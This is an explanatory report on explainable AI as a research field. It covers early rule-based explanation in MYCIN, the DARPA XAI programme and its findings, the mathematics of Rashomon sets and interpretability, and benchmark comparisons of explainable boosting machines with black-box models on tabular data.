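# Explainable AI as a research field: high performance, explanation and human–machine cooperation

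## The aims of explainable AI and the terms it uses

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field that develops and tests ways to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its methods come from computer science, though psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars also work in it. The systems it studies range from programs that follow hand-written rules to neural networks, which learn from examples and may contain millions of numerical values that no programmer chose. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) call the field burgeoning "once again", because computer scientists had worked on the same problem decades earlier.

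### Programs that printed their reasoning

In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. It used rules that the group had collected from medical experts. One rule took two laboratory findings about a bacterium and concluded, with a certainty of 0.8 out of 1, that the organism was *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how such a program could explain its reasoning. MYCIN kept a tree of its goals and of the rules it had tried for each. If it asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY, and the program printed the rule it was working on, the conditions already met and the conclusion that would follow from the answer. Typing WHY again moved one goal up the tree, and typing HOW moved down it to the rule or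 the physician's earlier answer that had supplied a fact.

This facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history from inside the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then noticed that an English version would be useful to a physician. In a survey almost ten years later, 200 physicians ranked good explanations first among the requirements for an acceptable consultation program.

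William Clancey found the limits of these printed steps when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could print the rule but could not explain that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, because nobody had put that reason into the program. It also asked some questions in a particular order only because someone had typed in the rules in that order. Such a trace records exactly what the program did, but it may still give a person no grounds for believing the result. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) follows the later development from plain traces to separate explanation modules, some of which adapted their output to the user.

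Rule-based systems declined for other reasons. They were expensive to build and coped badly with the complexity of the real world, and methods that learn from data did better. But learned models have no rules to print. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, illustrate this loss with a formula for rent: 2.1 times the floor area, plus 0.6 times the number of bedrooms, plus 500. It is easy to see from this formula how a flat's size affects its rent. The pattern is harder to see if the formula first turns area and bedrooms into two intermediate quantities and then computes the rent from those. A deep neural network can have thousands or millions of such quantities.

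### The main terms, in one loan decision

Suppose a bank uses a computer model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan, and a loan officer looks at the prediction when deciding whether to lend.

**Performance** is how well a system does its task, usually measured as predictive accuracy on cases it has not seen. The bank would set aside some old loans with known outcomes, train the model on the others, and count how often it correctly predicts the outcomes of the loans set aside.

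An **interpretable model** is one whose workings a person can follow without a second model to explain them. Here it might be a list of four or five rules about income, debts and missed payments, which the officer could apply by hand. What counts as interpretable depends on the field of use, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, holds that no all-purpose definition is possible.

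A **black-box model** is one whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. If the bank combined the votes of a thousand decision trees, the officer would see only an application go in and a score come out. Rudin also counts secret models as black boxes, such as a short formula that a vendor refuses to disclose.

A **post-hoc explanation** is an account of a black-box model's output that a separate method produces after training. For example, a bank officer might read that an applicant's score was low mainly because of missed payments. The explanation's **faithfulness** is how well it describes what the model actually computed. Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful, because if one were, the bank could use it instead of the model, and that an explanation which agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten.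 An explanation can also match the model's output without being faithful. If income and postcode are correlated in the bank's data, a rule about postcodes may reproduce the scores of a model that uses only income. Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations meant to stand in for a whole model, since a statement about one applicant can leave out a lot without being false.

**Sociotechnical** describes an approach that treats a technology and the people, roles and organisation around it as one system. For the bank, this includes whether the officer may overrule the score, how many minutes each application gets, what the applicant may ask, and who is responsible for a bad loan. Langer and colleagues distinguish five groups with an interest in such a system: its users, its developers, the people its outputs affect, the organisation that deploys it, and regulators. A developer wants to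 find errors, the officer wants to know how far to trust the score, and the applicant wants fair treatment, so an explanation that helps one may be useless to another.

Researchers use "explainable" and "interpretable" inconsistently, and some treat them as synonyms. Rudin treats them as opposites, using "explainable" for machine learning that adds post-hoc explanations to black boxes and arguing that interpretable models should replace it. The US research programme described below used "explainable" as the umbrella term and treated interpretable models as one way to achieve explainability. A bank's rule list would therefore be a success for explainable AI in the programme's sense, but an argument against it in Rudin's. The umbrella sense is more common as a name for the field, and this report uses it.

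### The DARPA programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, planned a programme on explainable AI in 2015. It published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), on 10 August 2016, and the funded research ran from May 2017 to 2021. The programme manager, David Gunning, set out two goals in a progress report, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017). The programme was meant to produce more explainable models "while maintaining a high level of learning performance" and to enable human users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA had in mind users who were not programmers, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's recommendations to follow up, or an operator who must decide when to send out an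 autonomous vehicle.

DARPA assumed in the call that these goals conflict, writing that there "is an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability: the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, while the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, illustrated this for a meeting with prospective bidders the day after the call, using a chart that plotted families of learning methods by prediction accuracy and explainability. The positions on the chart were not based on measurements, and Gunning labelled the explainability axis "notional".

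Rudin argued that the chart depicts a myth. Its axes have no units, and a fair version would be hard to construct because it might compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network. It also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas practitioners look at a model's results, correct the data and train again. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant improvements. These objections discredit the chart as evidence but don't rule out the tension, because the grid project is only one example and DARPA had written "often", not "always". Gunning and Aha were more tentative in their 2019 account of the programme, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, writing only that there "seems to be" a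 tension.

DARPA proposed three strategies for getting more explainability at little cost in performance.

- *Deep explanation* keeps the neural network but changes its design or training so that its internal features mean something to people, or trains a second network to produce explanations. In one of Gunning's examples a system labels a photograph as a downy woodpecker and adds that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown.
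- *Interpretable models* replace the network with a method whose structure people can read, such as a short list of if-then rules or a model of causes and effects. DARPA wanted to fund these even where their performance was "less than optimal".
- *Model induction* leaves the existing model alone. The researcher varies the inputs, watches the outputs, and fits a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way. The result is a post-hoc explanation.

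Under model induction, the call also invited techniques that use "story generation" to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. The passage does not require these explanations to be faithful, and a plausible explanation of a loan refusal may not describe how the system reached its decision.

Gunning had expected eight to twelve teams for the technical work, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and DARPA chose eleven. Each had to build an explainable model and an interface to present its explanations. Rutgers University selected the training examples that would best teach a person how a model classifies. Texas A&M University used a deep network to make predictions and a shallow model, which imitated the network, to explain them. Charles River Analytics, a company in Massachusetts, experimented on trained networks to learn which features of a situation cause which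 outputs. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation. It included William Clancey, who had studied MYCIN's rules. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

Gunning and Aha held that only experiments with people, not automatic scores, could show whether an explanation works. The evaluation plan for the first phase therefore compared people using a system with explanations, with partial explanations and with none, as well as people using a conventional system that could not produce explanations. The teams were to measure users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. DARPA also listed the ability to correct the system's errors, though it thought this was beyond most methods of the day.

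### What the programme found

Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek reviewed the programme in *Applied AI Letters* in 2021 and reported that about 12,700 people had taken part in its studies. That is a lot of testing for this field. Langer and colleagues noted the same year that only a minority of papers on explanation methods had evaluated them. The figure is a total across many studies of different systems and tasks, so no single result rests on a sample of that size.

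The psychology team did not produce the computational theory of explanation that DARPA had asked for. The theory was to be software that predicted how effective a system's explanations would be, and the team was to test it against the results of the user studies. The four authors report that this proved "a bridge too far". Without such a theory, a developer has to try each new explanation on people to find out whether it helps. The team did produce a model of the steps between an explanation and its effects, with measures for each step, and a long review of the literature. In that review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) insisted that researchers evaluate the performance of the "human-machine work system", and not just of the AI or its users.

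The retrospective reports that training a system to explain itself can sometimes improve its performance, which runs against the chart. *VQA-E* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2018) found the same effect in visual question answering, where a system answers questions about pictures. A model trained to produce an explanation along with each answer gave better answers, and it beat the best earlier methods on a standard benchmark. *VisFIS* (2022), a study of models trained to rely on the parts of an image that people consider relevant, gives reason for caution about concluding that such a model improves because it has learned to reason as people do. Across the models studied, accuracy was only weakly linked to how closely the explanations resembled human ones (a correlation of 0.14 ± 0.19). Human-like explanations went with correct answers only where the explanations were also faithful to the model.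 A model can therefore give better answers and sensible-looking explanations even if the explanations don't describe how it reached the answers.

The Charles River team's work bears on both goals. Druce and colleagues trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent finished most or all of the first level and seemed to dodge opponents cleverly, but the team's explanation method produced no sensible explanations. After much debugging, the researchers tested the agent itself by removing enemies, marking parts of the board as already visited, or moving the player elsewhere. Each time, the score collapsed. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general policy that anyone could explain. It performed well only in the situations it usually met, which the team discovered by trying to explain its behaviour.

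The same team then tested explanations on people in a small combat scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each participant could command two groups of marines or hand one group to an AI helper that was good in some situations and poor in others. With explanations, participants understood better when the helper would do well, and they and the helper scored better together. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. This is direct evidence that explanations can help people work with a machine, but the researchers had adjusted the task until it was hard enough for help to matter and simple enough to explain. An earlier, more complex version had limited success because an hour with the explanations was too short for people without a background in AI to learn what the helper did.

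### Two claims that need different evidence

DARPA's goals correspond to two claims on which the whole field depends, and either could turn out to be false. The first is that a system can be explainable without losing much performance. The second is that explanations help people in human–machine cooperation, where a person and a machine both contribute to a task and adjust to each other. Either claim could be true without the other. The bank might find a rule list as accurate as its thousand trees, but see its officers make the same mistakes as before. Or its officers might decide better with post-hoc explanations of a model that performs better than any interpretable one.

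Mathematical proofs and benchmarks can help assess the claim about performance. A proof can establish when a simple model with nearly the best accuracy must exist, for instance when the Rashomon set (all models of a given class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best one) is large. A benchmark compares the errors of interpretable and black-box models on the same data. Neither shows whether the people concerned can follow the model classed as interpretable. Adding a post-hoc explanation to a black box leaves its accuracy unchanged, so this approach supports the claim only if tests show that the explanation is faithful.

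Researchers have to test the claim about people by observing people, and what they measure matters a great deal. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a review of 73 papers, found 30 different properties tested in user studies. Some concern the quality of the explanation as users see it, some its contribution to the interaction between person and AI, and some its contribution to what the two achieve together. Only the last group directly shows whether explanations help with the work, since a loan officer may like an explanation and feel sure of understanding it without approving better loans. These differences may explain some of the disagreement in the literature. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey by Rong and colleagues, who found that results on trust, usability, understanding and joint performance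 were often inconsistent across studies and attributed this mainly to differences in evaluation methods.

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of an explanation by giving it to some participants and not others, but they usually involve short tasks with little at stake. Field studies in workplaces capture factors that experiments leave out, such as time pressure, habit and responsibility, but have weaker control over causes. Surveys and legal texts record what people want from explanations and what institutions must provide. This kind of evidence can justify explanations without supporting either claim. For example, a bank may owe an applicant an explanation out of fairness even if explanations never improve its lending decisions.

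## Mathematical arguments about accuracy and simplicity

A bank that requires a loan model its officers can understand must choose from a smaller class of models. The best model in that class cannot fit past loans better than the best model in the full class, because the full class includes every model in the smaller one. It may still predict outcomes for next year's applicants more accurately. A flexible model can overfit, meaning it fits chance patterns in the old records that will not recur, and restricting the class reduces this risk.

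### What a restriction costs and what it saves

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analysed this choice without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone can mark each candidate model as interpretable or not, without looking at the training data. An algorithm then picks the model with the fewest training errors, either from the whole class or from the marked part of it. The chosen model's error on new cases has two components:

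error on new cases = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. The estimation error is the additional error that results when the algorithm, working from a limited sample, picks a different model. Narrowing the class can raise the approximation error but never lower it. It often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer models that fit the sample well by chance.

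Suppose the best loan model of any kind is wrong about 18% of applicants and the best readable one about 19%. If choosing a model from limited data adds an estimation error of 4 points when the bank searches all models and 2 points when it searches only readable ones, the total error rates are 22% and 21%. With enough data, both estimation errors shrink towards zero, and the unrestricted model is more accurate by one point. The standard bound on estimation error is roughly proportional to √(d/m), where m is the number of training cases and d measures how flexible the class of models is, so four times the data halves the bound. When a class contains a nearly perfect model, the bound can fall much faster, in proportion to d/m. Overfitting may therefore add little error in a wide class that fits almost perfectly, and restricting the class then reduces error only slightly.

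So a restriction can reduce accuracy, leave it unchanged or improve it, depending on the data and the class. This rules out any theorem that interpretability always reduces accuracy or that it never does. The philosophers Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, remark that many writers take the trade-off for granted although they know of no proof that it exists.

### Many models that predict equally well

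Rudin and several co-authors have tried to show that, for one large family of problems, using a simpler model usually loses very little accuracy. They start from an observation that the statistician Leo Breiman published in 2001. Rudin (2025) recounts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman noticed a dataset often has "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same error rate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Breiman meant it as a warning that two statisticians could each fit a model that passed the usual tests and reach different conclusions about how nature works.

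*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with credit data from the scoring company FICO. Four quite different models predicted default with 72% to 74% accuracy, but they relied on different inputs. Scrambling an external estimate of the applicant's risk raised the loss of a set of boosted decision trees by 18%, but raised the loss of a two-layer additive model (one that adds up separate contributions from the inputs) by only 1%.

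The formal object is the Rashomon set, which Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define as follows:

R(ε) = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Here F is the class of models, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model in F, and ε is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1–3% of accuracy as a typical tolerance. If the best loan model has an error of 20% and the tolerance is one point, the set contains every model in F with an error of at most 21%. The set can be defined using error on the training data, which researchers can measure, or error over all cases the model might be used on, which they cannot measure.

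A tolerance of this size roughly matches the precision of ordinary tests. Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 test cases right. The standard error of that figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 77.5% to 82.5%. Many different models would have accuracies in that range.

Comparing two models case by case, however, can reveal a difference that their separate scores do not. Say that model A gets 81% and model B 79% of the same 1,000 cases right. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the 2-point gap is weak evidence that A is better. But suppose there are only 60 cases where one model is right and the other wrong, with A right on 40 and B right on 20. If the models were equally good, those cases would split like 60 tosses of a fair coin, and the difference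 between the two counts would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 8. A difference of 20 is then fairly strong evidence that A is better.

### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova and colleagues first present the argument as a lottery. In their example, 1% of 100,000 models belong to the Rashomon set, and 526 of the 100,000 are drawn at random to serve as the "simple" class. The chance that every draw misses the set is about 0.99 to the power of 526, or half a percent, so the simple class almost certainly contains a near-best model. If 5% of the models are in the set, 104 draws are enough. They acknowledge that nobody chooses simple models by lottery. The draw represents the idea that simple models are scattered fairly evenly among complex ones.

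Their main theorem replaces the lottery with an assumption about approximation, and its proof runs roughly like this:

1. Measure the distance between two models by how much their outputs differ across the possible inputs.
2. Assume that every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within some small distance δ.
3. Assume that the loss changes smoothly, so that two models at distance δ differ in loss by at most Kδ for some fixed number K. Then if a model is inside the Rashomon set with at least Kδ of the tolerance to spare, all models within δ of it are in the set too. Together they form a "ball".
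4. Pack as many of these balls into the set as will fit without overlapping. Each ball contains a simple model, and no two balls share one, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls.

A larger set has room for more balls, but the number depends on how much its members differ. A million neural networks with nearly identical outputs would all fit into one ball.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Semenova and colleagues support it with known results on how well one kind of function can approximate another, and some of these guarantees weaken quickly as the number of inputs grows. For one broad family of functions of d inputs, a step function with N pieces has an error bound proportional to N to the power of −1/d. Halving that bound takes four times as many pieces with two inputs, and more than eight million times as many with the 23 inputs in the FICO data. Simple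 models can do much better on real data than a worst-case bound suggests. Rudin and colleagues found a decision tree with seven leaves that reached about 72% accuracy on the FICO data, but they had to fit the tree to learn this because the theorem alone could not establish it.

### Why noisy outcomes help

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that many real datasets have large Rashomon sets because their outcomes are partly random. For example, two applicants with identical records may behave differently because one loses a job.

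Part of the reason is that random noise brings models' error rates closer together. If a fraction ρ of outcomes flips at random, a model's error changes from L to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L. With a quarter of outcomes flipped, errors of 10% and 12% become 30% and 31%. The gap has halved, so a tolerance of one percentage point now includes the second model. Whether this is an advantage depends on where the noise comes from. If repayment really is that random, a lender loses only one point of accuracy by choosing the second model, but if clerks recorded a quarter of the outcomes wrongly, that model is still two points worse at predicting what actually happened.

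Semenova and colleagues describe a longer path with four steps. Noise makes the measured loss more variable. Higher variance widens the gap between performance on the training data and on new data. The analyst notices this gap when testing on held-out data and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is close to the best. They proved this last step for decision trees under certain conditions, and it held in their calculations on 19 datasets. In another experiment, they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and counted the small decision trees in the Rashomon set. On average, the number of these trees rose with the noise.

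They concede that the link from noise to larger sets rests mostly on experiments. The argument has two further gaps. First, the last step compares each model with the best of its own class, so a high fraction of near-best shallow trees does not mean that shallow trees match deep ones, which only the analyst's test on held-out data can establish. Second, the packing theorem needs a loss that changes smoothly, but most of the noise theorems use a loss that jumps because it counts right and wrong answers, so the two halves of the argument do not yet form one proof.

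### The case for replacing black boxes

Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, people should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. The mathematics offers a reason for her complaint that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful. Many models can predict a noisy outcome well, but a black box's output is not noisy, because the same application always gets the same score. A simple explanation therefore has to imitate one fixed, complicated function, and Rudin and colleagues expect it to lose accuracy in doing so. The bank might find a short rule list that predicts repayment as well as its thousand trees, even though no short rule list reproduces the trees' scores.

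Rudin's practical arguments draw on COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 items of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge could spot this omission at once if the model were public. A list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. But Rudin thinks, based on the documentation, that COMPAS would count as interpretable if its owner published it, so the example is a stronger argument against secrecy than against complexity.

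Rudin suggests two possible legal rules. The stronger would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule is easier to enforce because a company can always report the result of a search, whereas a failed search does not prove that no good interpretable model exists. Rudin and colleagues later proposed interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions, except when a model is 100% accurate, nobody needs a reason, or building an interpretable model is impractical.

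Rudin's 2025 essay puts the mathematical claim more strongly. Breiman believed that accurate models must be complex, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin writes that the Rashomon effect "nullifies" it. She thinks Breiman was misled because the models he counted as simple were linear models and trees from his own 1984 program CART, which never optimises the tree as a whole. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had told Breiman at the time that a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception, and Rudin replies that it is the norm. In April 2026, according to a conference report by INFORMS (2026), a society for operations research, she said that earlier work had confused the limits of algorithms with those of model classes.

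This is a fair correction of Breiman, but "nullifies" is stronger than the theorems justify. A simple model in the Rashomon set may still be less accurate than the best model by the full tolerance. For a lender with 100,000 applications, a loss of one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong predictions. Noise alone also doesn't guarantee that a simple model will perform nearly as well as the best one. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no inputs, every combination is equally common, and the outcome depends on whether the number of yeses is odd, except that chance reverses it 20% of the time. A decision tree that tests all ten inputs needs 1,024 leaves and is right 80% of the time, while a tree that uses fewer inputs does no better than a coin toss. Real tabular data rarely looks like this, but excluding such cases requires the approximation assumption, which Rudin states in her essay.

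She also limits the claim to noisy problems. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, and complex networks dominate on images and language. Rashomon sets can be tiny when a complicated function determines every outcome, but they aren't always. Nearly any method can read the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, because the classes lie far apart. Grote and Buchholz, responding to Rudin's earlier papers, object that her approach works for structured data with meaningful inputs, while machine learning brings its largest benefits elsewhere. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and for which they think accuracy should clearly come first. The objection narrows the argument's scope but doesn't refute it, since lending and parole decisions mostly rely on structured records.

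### Finding a simple model and understanding it

A simple model can be hard to find even when one probably exists. Dziugaite and colleagues give a textbook example in which requiring a readable rule makes learning harder. Suppose the right lending rule is to approve if A or B or C holds, where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all be true. Unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, no algorithm that must output a rule in this form can always find a good one in reasonable time. An algorithm can do the task in reasonable time if it may instead output one long list of three-way alternatives. But with 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 64,000 possible alternatives, and the resulting list may be impossible to read.

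Such results concern the worst case, and real problems are often easier. The seven-leaf tree for the FICO data, for example, took 8.1 seconds to compute. Finding every good tree is harder. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) reports that this still takes immense memory and computing time even for small trees, and offers a much faster approximation. For neural networks, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the exact computation as generally intractable. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more work and expertise, but argues that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model is worse than the extra effort.

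The theorems are also about simplicity, which is only a proxy for being understood. In the lottery version, a "simple" model is one that belongs to a smaller class. In practice, Rudin has in mind models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. That is closer to what an officer needs, but it still doesn't establish that the reader understands the model. Dziugaite and colleagues add that the same function can be readable in one form and unreadable in another.

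Breiman's original problem remains even when a reader understands the model perfectly. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, warns that when many models predict equally well but process the data differently, it is hard to draw conclusions or automate decisions from any one of them. Other models may be as accurate as the loan officer's rule list but use different inputs and reject different applicants. The officer can learn from the list exactly why it rejected someone, but not why people fail to repay.

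## Benchmarks on tabular data

Researchers run benchmark studies to measure how close simple models come to the best ones. These studies usually use tabular data, such as a bank's loan records, with a row for each case and a column for each input. The strongest interpretable model in the largest recent comparisons is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that sums one curve per input and a few terms for pairs of inputs.

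In *The Explainable Boosting Machine*, Kübler (2021) introduced the method to practitioners with the line "As accurate as gradient boosting, as interpretable as linear regression." Gradient boosting, for years the standard method for tabular prediction, adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. A benchmark can test the claim about accuracy, but the claim about interpretability concerns what people can understand.

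### Training and reading an explainable boosting machine

*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) describes the general design, an additive model. The model has a "shape function" for each input, a curve that turns the input's value into a number of points, and it adds up the points. The curves can bend in any way, so the model can be more accurate than a linear one, which is limited to straight lines. It stays readable because the effect of one input does not depend on the others. The EBM relaxes this condition slightly by including joint effects for some pairs of inputs.

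To predict loan defaults, the training procedure runs as follows:

1. Give every applicant the same starting score, based on the overall default rate.
2. Fit a very small decision tree to the errors that remain, and let it use only one input, such as income. The tree might find that applicants below a certain income default more often than the model currently predicts.
3. Add a small fraction of that correction to the income curve. Then move to the next input and fit a tree to whatever error is left.
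4. After the last input, return to the first, and continue for many rounds. Because each correction is tiny, it matters little which input goes first.
5. Add up all the trees that used income. Each of them depends on income alone, so their sum does too, and it fits on one plot. Do the same for every other input.
6. Keep these curves fixed and look for the pairs of inputs that would reduce the remaining error most. Train small trees on the selected pairs, again in rotation, and plot each pair as a coloured grid.

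In ordinary gradient boosting a single tree may combine several inputs, so nobody can separate the finished model into one plot per input. In an EBM the separation is exact. The trees are only a way of drawing the curves, and to score an applicant, the bank looks up one value on each plot and adds them. With invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

| Term | Applicant's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
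| Starting score | | −1.5 |
| Income | £24,000 | +0.3 |
| Debt as a share of income | 45% | +0.4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | +0.9 |
| Years at current address | 6 | −0.2 |
| Income and debt together | £24,000 and 45% | +0.2 |
| Total | | +0.1 |

The points are on a logarithmic scale, and a total of s corresponds to a default probability of 1 / (1 + e^−s). The starting score of −1.5 means 18%, and this applicant's +0.1 means 52%. If the curve for missed payments is at −0.3 when there are none, the same applicant with a clean record would score −1.1, or 25%. The loan officer can check this with a calculator, and the explanation is completely faithful because the model computes its prediction from this same sum. Like a rule list, it explains the prediction but not why people default.

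Following the sum for one applicant is easier than reviewing the whole model. An EBM for the 23 inputs in the FICO credit data, with ten pairs of inputs added, would have 33 plots, far more than fit on Rudin's index card. Correlated inputs may also split an effect between their curves, making each curve misleading when read alone.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for additive models comes from medicine. In the 1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount the episode in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear method. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly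 chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

Another method in the project learned readable rules from the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they chose logistic regression because they feared that the networks had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see.

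Caruana and colleagues later fitted a forerunner of the EBM that included pairwise terms to data on about 14,000 pneumonia patients. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time on a plot. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who had probably also received faster care. Doctors could delete or redraw any of these terms without changing the rest of the model. The model had an AUC of about 0.86, slightly above the 0.85 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

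The readable rules had already exposed the asthma problem, though people often credit an additive model with the discovery. The 2015 study showed that a hospital could have seen such patterns without losing accuracy. Doctors would still have had to recognise them as dangerous, since the plot shows only that the predicted risk goes down.

The case also reveals a weakness in comparisons based on accuracy. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that treated asthma as protective would score better on the test. Correcting the mistake would make the model safer but could lower its benchmark score.

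### Additive models against the usual alternatives

Researchers had noticed small gaps between simple and complex models long before the EBM. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. Whether the remaining gain matters depends on the application.

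In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven modern additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tried many settings for each model, for a total of 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each combination of model and dataset. They also inspected the plots to judge how readable the models were. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data.

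A strict trade-off would mean that every gain in interpretability lowers accuracy, and a few additive models that perform as well as black boxes are enough to refute that. Interpretable models could still be less accurate on average across datasets. Twenty datasets are also too few to learn much about which models suit which kinds of data.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, used many more datasets but compared interpretable methods only with each other. They took 216 real-world datasets from a public collection, 137 for regression (predicting a number, such as a price) and 79 for classification into two categories, such as repayment and default. They tested nine methods on regression and seven on classification. The total of sixteen methods in their abstract counts four methods, including the EBM, twice because they were tested on both tasks.

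In Billa and colleagues' regression tests, the EBM ranked first, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula that fits the data), IGANN (a neural-network version of the additive model) and polynomial regression. Plain linear models, single decision trees and nearest-neighbour prediction ranked lowest. Although the EBM ranked higher than symbolic regression, their scores did not differ significantly, so a formula may sometimes do as well as a set of curves. The top three methods also ranked highest when the researchers made the test harder by withholding a quarter of the range of outcomes from training.

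For classification, the EBM did slightly better than the rest, and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped too much to produce a stable ranking, and the researchers could not predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would perform best. A bank that wants a readable model for predicting defaults should therefore try several types rather than settle on one in advance.

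Their results also show how much extra computing time interpretability can require. One method, which searches for the best small decision tree instead of growing a tree greedily, one split at a time, took about 100 times as long as the ordinary method. Its trees were much smaller and, if anything, slightly less accurate. The more flexible methods, including the EBM, needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as the basic ones. Billa and colleagues call this extra computation an "interpretability tax". It would be small for most lenders, as the researchers capped the final training of each model at five minutes on a single processor core.

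Model settings can determine which model performs better in such comparisons. The inventors of IGANN had earlier reported that it could outperform the EBM, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the earlier study having switched off the EBM's pairwise interaction terms.

### The arrival of tabular foundation models

The black boxes in these debates were mostly boosted trees, random forests and ordinary neural networks. Since then, developers have built tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. To use one, a bank supplies its old loans with their outcomes together with the new applications, and the network predicts the new outcomes without further training. Each prediction depends on the network's weights and potentially on every old loan in the table, so a loan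 officer cannot follow it as a sum of curves.

The most useful place to compare them with EBMs is TabArena, a continually updated public leaderboard. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, several of them about credit. Their reasons for rejecting the others included duplication, small size, poor documentation and the lack of a real prediction task. Methods receive Elo ratings, as chess players do. The rating of a default random forest is set at 1,000, and a 400-point lead over another method means that the higher-rated one should win on ten datasets for each one it loses.

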